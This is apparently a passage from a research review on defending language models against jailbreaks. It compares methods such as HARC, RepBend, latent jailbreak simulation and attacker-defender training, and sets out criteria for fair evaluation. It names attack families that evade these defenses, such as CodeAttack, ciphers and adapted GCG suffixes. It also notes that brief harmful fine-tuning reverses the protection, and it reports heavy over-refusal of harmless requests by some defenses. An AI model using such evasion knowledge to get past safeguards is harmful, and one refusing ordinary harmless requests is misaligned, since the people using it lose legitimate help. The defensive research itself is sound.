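p_harm is the cosine similarity between the activation at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction, and p_refuse is the cosine similarity between the activation in the template that follows and the refusal direction. For a harmful request, if p_harm is 0.4 and p_refuse is 0.1, the loss is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. It falls to zero once both reach 0.5. For harmless requests, the loss penalizes any positive value of either.

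The researchers apply the same idea to the first 32 tokens of the answer, in case the model recognizes the harm only while writing. They also train the model on ordinary refusals and penalize any change in how it answers harmless requests. They call the method coupling, but the loss raises each reading separately and doesn't make one depend on the other. Any link between them has to develop as the model learns from requests where both are high.

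The training data contained none of the test prompts. The table shows results for three of the four attacks. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the scores were rescaled so that 0 is the safest. These figures aren't attack success rates, because a score of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of the answers were fully harmful and the rest were refusals, or that every answer scored 2. The second row for each model is the best control, because it includes everything except the losses on the two directions. RepBend is another method that changes activations through training.

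| Model | PAIR | Persuasion | CodeAttack | Harmless XSTest requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 10.9% |
| control | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 6.5% |
| with HARC | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 3.5% |
| with RepBend | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 87.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 9.1% |
| control | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 9.6% |
| with HARC | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 2.6% |
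| with RepBend | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 100% |

HARC did better than the control against every attack in the table and refused fewer harmless requests. It lowered the score for the DeepInception attack to 0.01 on both models. Average scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and conversation hardly changed.

The training worked much less well against CodeAttack than against the other attacks. This fits the measurements described earlier, in which requests disguised as code looked almost harmless to the model before it answered. Strengthening the model's response to harm it recognizes can't help much when it doesn't recognize a request as harmful.

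The loss on the answer was supposed to cover this case, but the evidence that it does is mixed. On Llama, CodeAttack scored 0.22 when the researchers trained only on the answer's signals, 0.27 with only the request's, and 0.29 with both. On Qwen, training on the request's signals alone gave the best result, 0.27. The full method's clearest advantage was that it refused fewer harmless requests.

The pattern also held for larger models. On Llama 3.1 70B, scores for PAIR, persuasion and DeepInception fell below 0.01, and the score for CodeAttack fell from 0.69 to 0.24. The effect on harmless requests was less consistent. On Qwen 2.5 72B, refusals of these requests rose from 0.4% to 3.5% on XSTest and from 2.7% to 14.8% on CoCoNot. The protection is also easy to undo for someone who can change the weights. Fine-tuning the smaller Llama model on about 160 harmful examples returned it to its original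 behavior.

### Simulating jailbreaks inside the model

Removing one direction simulates only one way for refusal to fail. In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that this removal mostly produces direct compliance, whereas real jailbreaks also lead to role play, code and answers in other languages. Their method adds several vectors, one at a time, to the activations in an early layer and measures the average change each causes in a later layer. It searches for vectors that maximize the nuclear norm of these changes, which grows as the changes become larger and less alike. Two changes of length 1 have a nuclear norm of 2 if they are perpendicular and about 1.41 if they are identical. The researchers then train the model to refuse harmful requests no matter which of these vectors they add.

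*Steering Beyond the Support* (ICML 2026) uses a similar idea but leaves the model's weights unchanged. The researchers simulate jailbreaks by taking the model's activations for harmful requests it refuses and shifting them in directions found without any jailbreak examples. A steering mechanism then learns to push the simulated jailbreaks back toward refusal while leaving harmless requests alone. The researchers alternate these steps, looking for harder simulated jailbreaks as the defense improves. On three models and six families of real attacks, attack success rates were mostly below 5%.

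Paper Notes' machine-written summary, *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026), gives more figures, though they are less certain than the paper's own. On Mistral, the average score for harmful answers fell from 59.7 to 5.3 out of 100. The defense wrongly refused between 16% and 23% of harmless requests in a test of borderline cases. When attackers optimized GCG suffixes to get around the steering, the score on Mistral rose from 7.1 to 15.5, still far below the 63.3 without a defense.

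The summary also reports a direct test of AlphaSteer, an earlier steering method, on held-out families. After training on real jailbreaks from some families, AlphaSteer kept scores between 1.8 and 8.4 for those families, but scores were above 30 for the families left out. This seems to conflict with Ball and colleagues' finding that one family's vector can stop jailbreaks from others. The difference may be that they steered every prompt, while AlphaSteer has to recognize which prompts need steering so that it leaves harmless ones alone. It may fail to recognize new attacks, as Kirch and colleagues' probes did.

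Simulated jailbreaks may not cover every real one. During training, the simulated activations covered more and more of the space that real jailbreaks occupy, and the researchers think this helps explain why the defense improved. But coverage and the defense could both improve with training without one causing the other. According to Paper Notes, the researchers acknowledge that Base64 and other ciphers may produce activations that their method can't simulate.

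### Training an attacker and a defender in turn

In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) started from published attacks rather than a theory about activations. They had GPT-4o extract strategies such as code, ciphers, persuasion and role play from ten jailbreak papers. An attacker model based on DeepSeek-R1 used these strategies to write prompts for 4,000 harmful requests. The defender was a version of Llama 3 8B already hardened with circuit breakers, a method that disrupts the activations behind harmful answers.

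The attacker analyzed its failures and revised its strategies, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the prompts that worked. They then trained the defender to refuse those prompts, mixing in ordinary conversations to keep it useful. They ran this cycle twice.

To measure progress, they gave the attacker eight tries at each of 100 new requests. Its success rate rose from 55% to 73% as it learned, and training the defender cut this to 4%. In the second round, the attacker recovered only to 9%, and training the defender further lowered that to 7%. The defender had trained against the same attacker's strategies, so the drop to 4% shows that its defenses carry over to new requests, but doesn't show whether they carry over to a new family of attacks. The later rise to 9% is more informative because the attacker had a chance to look for new weaknesses.

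A better test used five attacks that weren't in the ten papers. Four succeeded less than 4% of the time even before the new training, so they left little room for improvement. The fifth was SAA, the mix of template and optimized suffix that some activation probes had failed to detect. Its success rate fell from 100% to 96% after the first round and to 38% after the second. That suggests training against some attacks gives some protection against others, which would be surprising if jailbreaks were unrelated tricks.

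But the result depends on the judge. A language model judge rated most of the original defender's answers to SAA as safe, while a rule-based judge counted every attack as a success. Wang and colleagues mention that unreadable text affected judges elsewhere in the study, which may explain part of the disagreement. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore be a change from garbled text to clear refusals.

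They also don't report how often the model wrongly refused harmless requests, and XSTest couldn't fairly measure this because they had included it in the training data. The average score on tests of general ability stayed at about 56%, but accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 75.4% to 68.5%, while the score on one coding test rose from 28.7% to 42.7%.

### What a fair test needs

*AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defense that learns which attention heads to strengthen or weaken. A version trained only on plain harmful requests rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, and one also trained on human-written jailbreaks and GCG attacks rejected 96.6%. Both refused about 10% of harmless requests in a test of over-refusal.

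So this defense hardly needed examples of jailbreaks, as one would expect if it strengthened something general. But an average across jailbreak families can hide one that still gets through. A fair test should leave whole families out of training, report the results for each one separately, and not use them to choose the defense's settings, since choosing the settings that best stop an attack is a way of training on it.

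Tests of a defense should also let attackers adapt to it. *TERM* (2026) uses the same attack prompts against every defense on a given model, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't let an attacker adapt. *HARC* likewise took its test prompts from the sets released with each attack. This limitation matters most for PAIR, which relies on rewriting a request after each failure. *HARC*'s PAIR score therefore measures how well the model resists existing PAIR prompts, and a new PAIR search against the trained model might succeed more often.

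Adaptive evaluations from 2025 and 2026 generally found that defenses were much weaker against attacks tailored to them. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* showed this for earlier activation-based detectors, and *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking* showed it for 12 hardened models.

RepBend was the best method on Qwen at preventing harmful answers, but it also refused every harmless XSTest request, which shows why defenses need to be tested for usefulness too. Rates of wrong refusals are hard to compare across studies because the harmless requests in some tests sound much more suspicious than those in others. The 16–23% for steering with simulated jailbreaks and HARC's 2.6–3.5% come from different tests, so they don't show which defense wrongly refuses more often. Neither ReFAT nor HARC reports results for harmless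 requests written as jailbreaks, like the ones in WildJailbreak.

### What success and failure can establish

A defense can work even if the explanation behind it is wrong, since almost any extra training on refusals may help. Suppose a defense would succeed 80% of the time if the explanation is right and 50% of the time if it's wrong. Success then multiplies the odds in favor of the explanation by 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, which would raise confidence in it from 50% to about 62%.

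Now suppose the defense must beat a control trained on the same data, on attack families that neither model was trained on. If a correct explanation would pass this test 80% of the time and a wrong one only 10%, passing multiplies the odds that the explanation is correct by 8 and raises confidence from 50% to 89%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the controls for ReFAT and HARC are more valuable than a low attack success rate alone.

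Those controls show that changing the activations helped, but not fully why. Removing the refusal direction during training might work because attacks remove it too, or because any strong disturbance forces the model to use more of the available evidence of harm. Training another model with equally large disturbances in unrelated directions would help separate these explanations. Yu and colleagues compared the refusal direction with 99 random vectors and found that it did unusual damage to refusal, but they didn't train models to resist the random ones.

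A failed defense is also ambiguous evidence about the proposed mechanism, because the training may not have produced the intended change. When *HARC* trained Qwen with circuit breakers, the settings that had worked for Llama barely reduced the success of attacks. Even with longer training and other layers, the average harmfulness score fell only from 0.63 to 0.51. Paper Notes lists a drop from 33.3 to 5.7 out of 100 for circuit breakers on the same model. The two tests used different attacks and judges, but such a large difference in results is a reason not to reject an explanation after one disappointing training run.

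After HARC training, the model's internal representations of DAN and PAIR prompts had moved close to those of ordinary harmful requests along the harmfulness and refusal directions, while CodeAttack prompts remained near harmless ones. The training therefore never made the model treat CodeAttack prompts as harmful, so the attack's continued success isn't evidence that the model would still comply if it recognized the harm.

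The researchers suggest including disguised prompts when computing the directions. They could use some encodings for this and test the model on others. If prompts in the new encodings then registered as harmful but the model was still no more likely to refuse them, that would be evidence against the explanation itself.
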